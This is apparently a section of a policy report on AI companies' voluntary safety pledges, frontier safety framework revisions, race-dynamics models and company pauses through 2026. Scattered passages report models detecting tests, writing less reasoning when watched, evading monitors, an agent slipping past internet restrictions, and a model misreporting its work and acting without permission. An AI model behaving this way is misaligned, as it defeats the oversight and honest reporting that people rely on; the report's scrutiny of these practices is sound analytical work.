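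### Missed deadlines and thin compliance

The Seoul commitments are easier to check because they called for a document by a set date. In the weeks before the Paris summit in February 2025, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI made new safety commitments. In *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, Peter Wildeford praised them and asked what had happened to Mistral, the leading French developer, which had signed in Seoul.

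Mistral was not the only signatory that failed to honour the commitment. In November 2025, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* reported that eight of the 20 had not done so, including all three Chinese companies, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found 12 published frameworks, which is consistent with that count. So months after the deadline, 60% of the signatories had published a framework.

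Developers did worse at keeping an earlier promise. At the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. When Computer Weekly asked the British government whether voluntary commitments were enough, it pointed to the new agreements reached in Seoul, which it said "speak for themselves".

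The White House commitments had similar problems after a year. Companies had agreed to pay attention to whether a model could copy itself, but Meta and Microsoft did not appear to test for this, according to Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*. Meta replied that it did not test specifically for self-replication but did assess whether its models could carry out cyberattacks on their own, which could be a precursor. This only partly answers the criticism, since the commitments list cyberattacks and self-replication separately. But they call for such tests only "where relevant to the model's capabilities", so Meta could argue that it had kept its commitment.

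Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding flaws, show how a company can comply with a pledge without doing much. In 2024 the bounties at Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. OpenAI's excluded all problems with its models. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks AI companies, told Transformer that even a bounty with many such exclusions "arguably complies with the commitment". By the end of that year, Wang and colleagues gave both OpenAI and Microsoft full marks for bounties. Either the companies had widened their programmes or the scorers were more lenient than Stein-Perlman.

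Companies can overrate their own compliance. Meta said it had met the information-sharing commitment by publishing material about its models' abilities and limits. Wang and colleagues counted that as public reporting, which the White House had listed separately from information sharing. Salesforce claimed credit for a bug bounty, but they gave it no point because it didn't specify that the bounty covered AI systems.

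### Which promises companies keep

Companies seem most likely to keep a promise when doing so helps them sell their products or when they had already begun the promised work. For example, every company reported its models' capabilities, which helps sales. A head start may explain why the first seven signatories of the White House commitments scored 69% on average, while the eight that joined two months later scored a little over 40%. Both groups had at least 15 months to act before the scoring ended, so the extra two months probably mattered little. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing practices were closer to what the White House wanted.

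Scores follow the same pattern for membership of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body. Its six members took the top six places and averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged about 40%. The forum's published technical advice on meeting such commitments may have helped. But the members are also among the largest and richest AI companies, with more staff to write policies and more journalists asking about them.

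A shared technical standard probably helps too. Among the eight companies that did make images or audio, the average score for labelling them was about 84%, still higher than for any other commitment. Six of the eight sat on the steering committee of a coalition that sets a standard for recording where a picture or video came from. Engineers at those companies knew what to build, but they had no comparable standard for "empowering" a safety team.

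The Seoul commitments showed that when companies promise to publish a framework by a deadline, it is easy to spot those that don't, but a company can meet the deadline with a framework that promises very little. Stelling and colleagues assessed the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria and found many of the commitments too vague for a reader to tell whether a company had kept them.

Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges be specific, suit each company's role and let the public verify them. The Accord does poorly by this standard because Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, signed the same text as Anthropic, and outsiders have no promised way to see an audit. The Paris Call divides duties by role and would create a public record, but it leaves the common framework for later. Improving either one would not require much new infrastructure. Anthropic already keeps a web page that lists each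 of its voluntary commitments and what it has done about them, and any other signatory could do the same within weeks. Such a page would give critics specific claims to check, though it would not prove that the company was telling the truth.

### Whether pledges lead to law

Supporters of voluntary pledges see them as a trial run for legislation. Companies can sign one in weeks, and lawmakers can watch what works before making it compulsory. The White House designed the 2023 commitments to last until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" came into force. The best evidence for this view is the safety frameworks that companies pledged at the Seoul summit, which California's SB 53 made a legal duty for large developers in January 2026, 20 months later.

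Pledges can also outlast binding rules. Trump's administration rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but the voluntary commitments that Biden secured stayed in place. They had fairly little value, though, because no one was checking whether companies kept them.

Critics worry that a pledge lets a government appear active while it avoids regulating. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, did not object to the content of the Paris Call when Canada signed it. But he told Global News that it would never work without regulators to follow up, "because it hasn't worked before" (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*).

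The Accord is stronger evidence for the critics than the Seoul commitments are. Its text allows that the four layers may one day become law, and Amodei called it only "a start". But the Trump adviser David Sacks treated it as if the work were finished, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. This does not prove that the Accord delayed a law. Trump had resisted new safety rules before anyone signed it, so Washington probably would not have passed a law without it.

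A pledge is more useful to lawmakers when it leaves a public record. California's legislators could read companies' published frameworks and see that some reported too little. Under the Accord, the most informative documents will be auditors' reports to company boards, which Congress will not see unless a company chooses to share them or Congress demands them.

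## Safety frameworks and how companies revise their own limits

The safety frameworks that companies promised in Seoul contain the industry's main rules on when to stop. Each company writes its own rules, decides whether a model has triggered them, and can change them later.

### One commitment from start to finish

OpenAI first applied its strictest rule in August and September 2026, to its model GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. OpenAI may release a model that reaches the High threshold only with adequate safeguards, and a model that reaches the Critical threshold also needs them during development.

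In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can invent and carry out an attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal.

| Step | What the framework requires | What OpenAI did with Astra | Where OpenAI has discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Compare the model with the written definition | Used the definition from April 2025 | What counts as "many" systems, or as "hardened" ones |
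| Test | Run automated tests, and expert studies if the results are unclear | Ran both | Which tests to use and what score matters |
| Judgement | An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends, company leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them | Rated Astra Critical on 1 September | Leaders may reject the group's advice |
| Safeguards | "Sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Trained Astra to refuse more attacks, isolated it and monitored its actions | How much risk may remain |
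| If safeguards are not ready | "Halt further development" until OpenAI has specified standards for Critical models | Delayed some training and the release | When the standards are good enough |

The threshold decision was fairly clear. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on a test of writing attacks for known software flaws. Astra might have seen those flaws in its training data, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on this test than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also discovered and used two unknown flaws during the test. On 7 August, before it was certain, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had Critical ability, and it paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

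It is much harder to tell whether the safeguards were good enough. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59% for Sol. OpenAI also set traps modelled on the Hugging Face attack. Sol, without its usual safeguards, targeted the surrounding computer systems in 56% of those tests, while Astra never did. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra is better than Sol at controlling the reasoning it writes down and can sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers tell it to. The framework sets no minimum refusal rate and no maximum failure rate for monitors, so outsiders can't tell whether these results are good enough to pass. OpenAI decided that they were and released Astra on 3 September.

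The rule was also incomplete, because in April 2025 OpenAI had no safeguard standards for Critical models. It expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the update as planned. Two weeks later, in a single post, OpenAI confirmed Astra's rating, explained what safeguards for a model with that rating must cover, and declared Astra's safeguards adequate. OpenAI had slowed Astra's development in the meantime, although the framework calls for a "halt".

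Vague wording can also lead to disputes over whether a company has followed its framework. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking California's AI safety law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI denied this and said its framework's language was ambiguous. A company that benefits from ambiguity in its own rules has little reason to fix it until someone complains.

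### When a company must stop

Anthropic has changed its answer to this question more than OpenAI has. Its original policy of September 2023, as quoted by PC Gamer, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the AI governance research group GovAI interprets this as a commitment to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

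Anthropic withdrew that promise in February 2026. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to delay in only two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automating AI research.

- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
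- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It must then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

The policy does not require Anthropic to stop in a close race with one careless competitor, which seems to be the most likely situation. Its conditions for pausing already matter, because Anthropic stated in a November 2026 securities filing that it had met the research threshold. The policy also says the company "would strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

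Anthropic has kept its stricter standards as recommendations for the whole industry. It recommends security that even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to defeat for any model that could replace the few experts who can design new biological weapons. Anthropic itself promises protections at least as strong as its current ones, applied to more kinds of use.

The new policy relies more on explanation. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months and explain why the benefits of its models justify the risks. The chief executive and a designated safety officer normally approve the report. If the argument for going ahead depends heavily on what competitors are doing, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to protect the company's public mission, must approve it too. This is a real check on executives, but it sets no fixed threshold for refusing to go ahead.

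OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, scored each model after taking its safeguards into account. OpenAI could release a model only if it scored "medium" or below, and could develop it further only if it scored "high" or below. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI measures a model's ability without safeguards and then judges whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough. A very capable model could also pass under the old system if its safeguards lowered its score, so the change is less of a retreat than it looks. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, calls the new structure more sensible but concludes that the document "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI does not specify how sure it must be that safeguards work.

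The 2025 version also lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable protection. Fortune (2025) reported that this clause drew immediate criticism. OpenAI must first confirm that the release has happened, judge that adjusting its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also stay "more protective" than the other developer. That would be easy if the other developer had no safeguards, so the main constraint is the condition about overall risk, which OpenAI judges for itself.

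Even so, OpenAI's clause is stricter than Anthropic's current policy in one way. OpenAI's duty to stop applies unless the company can show that a careless rival has changed the situation, while Anthropic's applies only once the company has strong evidence about its rivals. When nobody knows much about what rivals are doing, only OpenAI has a duty to stop.

Under the framework that Google DeepMind (2025) announced in September 2025, the company releases a model that has reached a critical capability level only after reviewing the case that its risks are manageable. The update extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. It also made the threshold for that research capability vaguer, although the announcement described the company's capability levels as "sharpened". Zhu (2026) points out in *Silent Revision* that the previous version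 gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example, while the new one refers only to "historical rates".

Meta's 2025 framework set blunter limits: the company would stop developing a model it judged a critical risk and would not release one it judged a high risk. The 2026 revision mostly adds material. Zhu counts 57 new commitments, 13 stronger ones and 11 that Meta weakened, removed or moved elsewhere. These counts can't show whether the rule on stopping development became stricter.

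### How much the frameworks commit companies to

Stelling and colleagues based their 65 weighted criteria on how industries such as aviation and nuclear power manage risk. They applied the criteria to the twelve frameworks in December 2025 and supported the resulting 780 scores with quotations. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

Low scores against aviation's standards are not very surprising, since aviation had decades of accidents to learn from. It is fairer to compare AI companies with what their own industry already does. A developer that adopted the best practices found across the twelve companies would have scored 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, where doing so would have raised a typical company's score from 20% to 75%. Most of the companies described no executive in charge of risk, and seven of the twelve scored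 zero on internal audit, although neither measure would require a scientific breakthrough.

The frameworks did worst where readers most need precision. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them. Most scored close to zero on looking for previously unknown dangers. Companies often promised only that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development.

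Like the scores for the White House commitments, these scores are based on companies' documents rather than their conduct. Anthropic's score predates the February 2026 rewrite of its framework. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is broader, with 33 indicators in six areas in the edition that Stelling and colleagues describe, so a company's grade depends on much besides its framework.

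### Changes that companies did not point out

Louis Yiven Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, compared successive versions of the twelve companies' frameworks to see whether each company was tightening or loosening its rules, which a single score cannot show. He collected every public version he could find and traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions. He counted a change as material if it altered, for example, what a commitment covers, what triggers it, how binding it is or what happens afterwards.

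Zhu checked each material change and called it silent if a reader could not learn of it from the company's own explanation of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post. For example, OpenAI promised in 2023 to keep enabling outside research and government access. The 2025 version of its framework left outside testing largely to OpenAI's discretion, and none of the 12 items in its changelog mentioned this.

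Eight of the revisions came with an explanation, and those eight contained 392 material changes. The explanations omitted 118 of the changes (30%) and described another 134 only in general terms. For example, a company might write that it had made its safeguard requirements less prescriptive without saying which ones. Counting those 134 as omitted too gives the strict figure of 64%.

| Revision | Material changes | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Silent (strict) | Silent (lenient) |
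|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, 2023 to 2025 | 42 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |

Excluding new commitments, 75% of the material changes across all 12 revisions weakened, removed or moved a commitment. On the strict measure, companies did not mention 70% of these changes, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. So a reader who relies on company announcements will get an overly favourable picture. xAI published no explanation for any of its four revisions.

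The "silent" changes weren't secret, since anyone could have found them by comparing the two texts, and Zhu draws no conclusion about motive. People who write a changelog may just remember the new things they worked on. Anthropic makes the comparison easy for most of its revisions by publishing a redline, a copy with every edit marked, but it didn't publish one for version 3.0, its largest revision.

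The exact percentages depend on Zhu's method. If he counts changed sections instead of individual commitments, the strict figure falls from 64% to 49% and the lenient one from 30% to 20%. AI models did the first round of coding and the reliability checks, and no person other than Zhu coded the changes independently. The models' coding often differed from his on whether a company had announced a change fully or only in part, so the 30% figure is the safer of the two. The count also gives every change the same weight, so deleting an example from a threshold counts as much as withdrawing a promise to pause.

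### The case for changing the rules

Companies wrote the first safety frameworks before anyone knew how to test for the dangers those frameworks describe. Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic and is married to its president, argued in 2024 that companies should publish if-then commitments anyway and improve them with practice. If they waited for the science to mature, dangerous models might arrive before any rules. A rough rule also makes a company start building tests and safeguards, which shows it which parts of the rule don't work.

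Anthropic's experience supports this. Its 2023 policy required tests with a safety margin, so that a model would stay below the danger level even after a sixfold increase in scale. The company found it could not measure this margin with confidence. It also finished one round of tests three days late, and concluded that testing every three months was making its teams rush. In October 2024 it disclosed these lapses, replaced the margin with informal estimates and extended the interval to six months (Anthropic, 2026). Both changes loosened the rules, but the longer interval may well have led to better tests.

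Anthropic gave a different reason for withdrawing its promise to pause. It argued that if a careful company stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace of development. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

If that is right, keeping the promise could harm the people it was meant to protect. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023. It had since learned mostly that other companies and governments would not follow, which made the promise harder to keep but did not make its models any safer. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments.

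### Honest revision and broken promises

A company's promise to stop is useful only if the company keeps it when stopping is expensive. Otherwise, the company is only promising what it would have done anyway. So why and when a company revises a rule matters more than whether the new rule is looser.

An honest revision is usually based on something the company has learned about the danger or how to measure it. Anthropic's revision of its safety margin is a good example, because no amount of spending would have let the company follow the original rule properly. Google DeepMind's change to its research threshold looks worse, because removing the only number made the rule harder to break without making it more accurate.

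In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that few employees could steal a model, and that the main biological danger came from large numbers of users getting around its safeguards. That reasoning may be right, but the timing was a problem. The company made the change eight days before it first applied the standard to a model, so it never had to meet the stricter version.

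The timing of the February 2026 rewrite is harder to interpret. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had written that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had crossed the threshold for automating AI research. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risks of misalignment. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by its latest model anyway, which suggests that it was not trying to avoid the work. It also changed the promise before it had to pause, and explained at length why. The change can fairly be called abandoning a promise, because Anthropic gave up a limit for competitive reasons. Anthropic was open about the main change but less open about many of the smaller ones.

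A later revision counts in Anthropic's favour. In July 2026 it narrowed the research threshold, so that a large contribution from AI would not count if overall progress stayed steady. A company that wanted to avoid its own limits could have used this change to avoid ever crossing the threshold, but Anthropic announced four months later that it had crossed it.

Companies also need to say how firm each rule is when they publish it. Anthropic called its policy both a "public commitment" and a "living document". Recruits and legislators may rely on a rule they take to be a commitment, which would be unwise if the rule is still a draft. Under Karnofsky's approach, a company could label each rule firm or provisional, and use "provisional" only for thresholds and tests it expects to improve.

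Zhu proposes that developers list every material change to their safety frameworks and say whether it strengthens or weakens a commitment. California's law requires developers to justify a revision but not to provide this list. A list would make weakened commitments easy to see but wouldn't prevent them. A company could make weakening a commitment harder by continuing to apply the old rule to any model already in training when it publishes the new one. This would keep a faulty rule in place a few months longer, but the company could not loosen a limit just as one of its models was about to reach it.

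## What happens when one company holds back

A company that keeps to strict limits may lose customers, staff and investors to a rival with looser ones. Anthropic gave competition as its main reason for withdrawing its promise to pause. Companies can face this pressure even if nobody is reckless or wrong about the danger.

### Why both companies rush

Suppose two companies are racing to build a powerful AI system, and each can either be careful or rush. The winner gains 100 unless there is a catastrophe, in which case each company loses L, whoever caused it. The risk of catastrophe is 5% if both are careful, 15% if one rushes and 25% if both do. If only one company rushes, it wins 80% of the time. If both make the same choice, each is equally likely to win.

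Take L to be 100. If both companies are careful, each has a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe and then an even chance of winning 100, which is worth 47.5 on average. The 5% risk of losing 100 takes away 5, leaving 42.5. The same method gives the other payoffs.

| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 42.5 | 2 |
| Company rushes | 53 | 12.5 |

Each company gets 10.5 more by rushing than by being careful, whatever its rival does, so both rush. Each then gets 12.5 instead of the 42.5 it would get if both were careful, and the public faces a 25% risk of catastrophe instead of 5%.

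A company does better by being careful only if L, its loss in a catastrophe, exceeds 205. Rushing raises its average winnings by 20.5, but it also raises the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points, which adds a tenth of L to its expected loss. The company would therefore have to stand to lose more than twice what it could win. Shareholders can't lose more than the company is worth, and much of an AI company's worth comes from the hope of winning. Executives might count a larger loss, since a bad enough catastrophe would kill them too.

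A smaller advantage from rushing would also help. If a lone rusher won only two thirds of the time, both companies would do better by being careful. The same would be true if the winner had to give 30 of its 100 to the loser. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) studies a related idea, a promise by companies to donate a large share of any enormous profits to good causes. In its model, such a promise can often make the race fully safe and leave every company better off. But the companies have to trust the winner to pay, and it might be hard to sue a company that had just built the world's most powerful technology.

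*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates rivalry from two other reasons companies develop AI too fast: they care more about the near future than the distant future, and they don't bear all of the danger they create. A company with no rivals would still have those two reasons.

### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built a more general model with any number of teams. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI avoids disaster, so a team that wins with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one.

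A team scores 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team scores 1 minus its "enmity" towards rivals. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster, and at 0 the team doesn't care who wins.

Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and some maximum. When the maximum is high, skill matters more than cutting corners, because teams usually differ by more than any of them could gain by dropping precautions. Armstrong and colleagues then worked out how much safety the teams would choose, depending on what they knew. Two of the results are simple, with safety never going above 1:

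If nobody knows any team's capability: safety = maximum capability ÷ (enmity × number of teams)

If everyone knows every team's capability: winner's safety = lead over the second team ÷ enmity

These formulas, and a longer one for teams that know only their own capability, give the following chances of disaster.

| Teams | Enmity | Maximum capability | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's |
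|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The race is safest when the teams know nothing about their own or each other's capabilities. A team that can't tell whether it is ahead has little reason to cut its precautions, because a small cut probably won't change who wins and makes a disaster more likely if the team was going to win anyway. When teams can see each other's capabilities, two that are close together know that a small cut could decide who wins. At an enmity of 1, the leader gives up just enough safety that the second team couldn't overtake it even with no precautions. If its lead is 0.3, its safety is also 0.3, and there is a 70% chance of disaster.

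This result seems to count against asking companies to publish more about what their models can do. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In its model, two companies can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Whenever the leading company gets ahead of that knowledge, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

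If the risk is low, both companies race. If it is high, racing is no longer stable, and the leader will pause to let safety or its rival catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible. Faster progress on safety makes restraint easier to sustain, which is another reason to fund safety research, but even very fast progress doesn't rule out a race. Hidden capabilities make restraint harder, because a company working in secret can build a large lead before its rival notices and responds.

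The models disagree mainly because Armstrong's teams choose once and can't react to each other. A team that learns a rival is close can use that only to decide how much safety to give up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company can slow down knowing that it will see if its rival speeds up. Frontier developers are closer to the companies in this second model, since they change their plans every few months. This favours telling rivals about a slowdown in a way they can check.

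Even then, rivals need some trust in each other. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find in *Racing to Ruin* that if each company thinks the other will probably never stop, both race until disaster strikes. With moderate trust, noticing sooner that a rival has stopped can at first make matters worse, because each company would rather wait for the other to stop first.

The main finding of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) is that people seem to take more risks when they are losing. In the paper's game, two players who always develop safely earn 59 each. A player who is always unsafe against a safe rival earns about 122, unless a disaster wipes out the winnings. Against a safe rival, unsafe play therefore has the higher expected payoff unless the chance of losing everything is above about 51.5%. If companies behave like the players, a leader that slows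 down may lead its rivals to take fewer risks, but a company that loses its lead by pausing may later cut corners to regain it.

### The "race to the top"

Amodei thinks competition can also make companies safer. When Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, some recruits join because of it, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. After a few have done so, he writes, the other companies become "much more interested" in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have the same effect.

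In the two-company example, care would be the better choice if a reputation for it were worth more than 10.5, only about a tenth of the prize. A reputation could plausibly be worth that much. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) also predicts that a good reputation will attract talent and customers.

But a reputation for care has to be worth more as the prize grows. If the prize rose from 100 to 1,000 and L stayed at 100, the reputation would have to be worth 195. Recruits and customers also have to be able to tell careful companies from those that only claim to be careful.

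The best evidence of copying is the spread of safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, and TIME reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind later released similar policies. OpenAI also followed Anthropic in promising access to embedded evaluators, though on weaker terms. In June 2026, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's peers had come to agree with policy positions it had held for years. He has an interest in saying so, and the peers may simply have reacted to the same evidence of danger. Writing a framework or admitting six evaluators is also a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a product.

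However, OpenAI and Anthropic have both rewritten their frameworks to allow for less careful rivals. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that Anthropic had dropped part of an early promise by May 2025. So Anthropic's reputation was not valuable enough to stop it from weakening its best-known safety practice.

### What companies have given up

Companies have held back on their own at least six times.

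| When | What the company held back | For how long | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | Anthropic: its first Claude chatbot | Until March 2023 | OpenAI launched ChatGPT |
| February 2025 | Anthropic: Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Almost a week | Hurried to release their own models |
| April 2026 | Anthropic: general release of Claude Mythos Preview | Unclear | OpenAI released a model it rated Critical for hacking five months later |
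| August 2026 | OpenAI: some training, including its largest planned run | Two weeks for some; longer for the largest run | Anthropic saw no need to slow down |
| September 2026 | OpenAI: work on its most capable models, and the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Unclear for the work; OpenAI cancelled the release | Anthropic kept updating its top models |
| November 2026 | Anthropic: training of its next model | At least six weeks | OpenAI called for shared limits |

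The 2022 decision was probably the most expensive relative to the company's size. Anthropic had about 50 employees when it chose to keep testing Claude instead of releasing it. ChatGPT came out about three months later, and TIME estimates that waiting probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei had hoped to avoid setting off a race, but one began anyway. He told TIME he suspected the decision was right but that it was "not totally clear-cut". The decision also led many people who worked on AI safety to trust Anthropic more.

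The 2025 delay cost much less. Staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons, just as he was closing an investment round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion. According to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which cites Bloomberg, almost a week of tests showed that the model was less powerful than staff had feared. Amodei, who didn't know in advance that the delay would be so short, still called the decision "painful".

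### The limited release of Mythos

Anthropic believed Mythos was much better at hacking than earlier models. In spring 2026, the company gave access to customers working on cybersecurity, who could use the model to find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar one.

It's hard to say how much revenue Anthropic gave up for safety. The model was very expensive to run, and Mowshowitz, in *AI #162*, thought this might also be delaying a wider release, although Anthropic could have charged more. A limited release doesn't slow a company's research if its own staff can keep using the model.

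The head start for defenders was also short, because OpenAI released Astra that September. A few months could still be very useful to a bank repairing its software, but other developers' progress limited how much time Anthropic could give defenders.

### OpenAI's pauses and the release of Astra

OpenAI slowed down in August after the attack on Hugging Face and Astra's strong results in hacking tests. For two weeks it stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release while it made its research systems more secure. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that OpenAI said it would not pass the cost of its new monitoring on to customers.

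OpenAI wouldn't say exactly when its slowdown had begun or when it would end, according to The Insider's *OpenAI объявила о замедлении разработки ИИ после сбоя в контроле над агентами*. That made it hard for even a willing rival to match the slowdown. Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, and the business site PYMNTS headlined its story "OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas".

The pause did not settle whether Astra was safe to release. Around half the time, Astra could detect that it was being tested, according to Rodriguez (2026), who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. When testers told Astra that someone was reading its reasoning, it wrote down much less of that reasoning. Rodriguez says the testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

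Being unable to tell whether a model is safe is different from finding that it is dangerous. OpenAI also had other evidence, including that Astra had behaved well in traps modelled on the Hugging Face attack. But Astra may have recognised the traps as tests, so the testers' doubts applied to much of that evidence too. A longer delay would have helped only if OpenAI had used it to develop better tests.

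OpenAI paused again in September. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after one of its agents got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. On 28 September it also scrapped the release of a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and went ahead with tasks without asking permission, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

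Altman said the cancellation was part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. If so, OpenAI may have given up little commercially, because customers don't want an assistant that lies about its work. The training pause is better evidence of a sacrifice. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the pause hurt its competitive position.

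Mowshowitz suggested that Anthropic respond by releasing no new top models until the end of the year, unless a competitor caught up. Anthropic had a clear lead at the time, so it would have lost fairly little by waiting. It kept updating its most capable models instead. OpenAI complained in November that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards.

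### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pre-training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its safety progress by then. OpenAI's pauses had followed security breaches, but Amodei said no incident had prompted this delay. Anthropic used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

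Amodei called the six-week delay "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would lose nearly half of it. But the delay applies only to pre-training, so Anthropic can keep improving the models it already has. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models, although Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* notes that it had updated two of its top models, Mythos and Fable, in recent months.

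To slow recursive self-improvement, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build more capable ones. If a company needs 90 days to build each generation with the help of the last one, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by about 16%. If AI cut the work to 14 days, the same wait would double the cycle. The rule therefore has a larger effect as development speeds up. For now the effect is probably small. Amodei himself recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days and says Anthropic may lengthen its own.

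It is too early to know whether rivals will copy either measure. Within hours, OpenAI published an essay calling for shared safety standards and limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. According to Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*, the essay pointed to OpenAI's September pause but proposed no way to enforce the limits. Webtekno adds that it is unclear whether that pause has ended.

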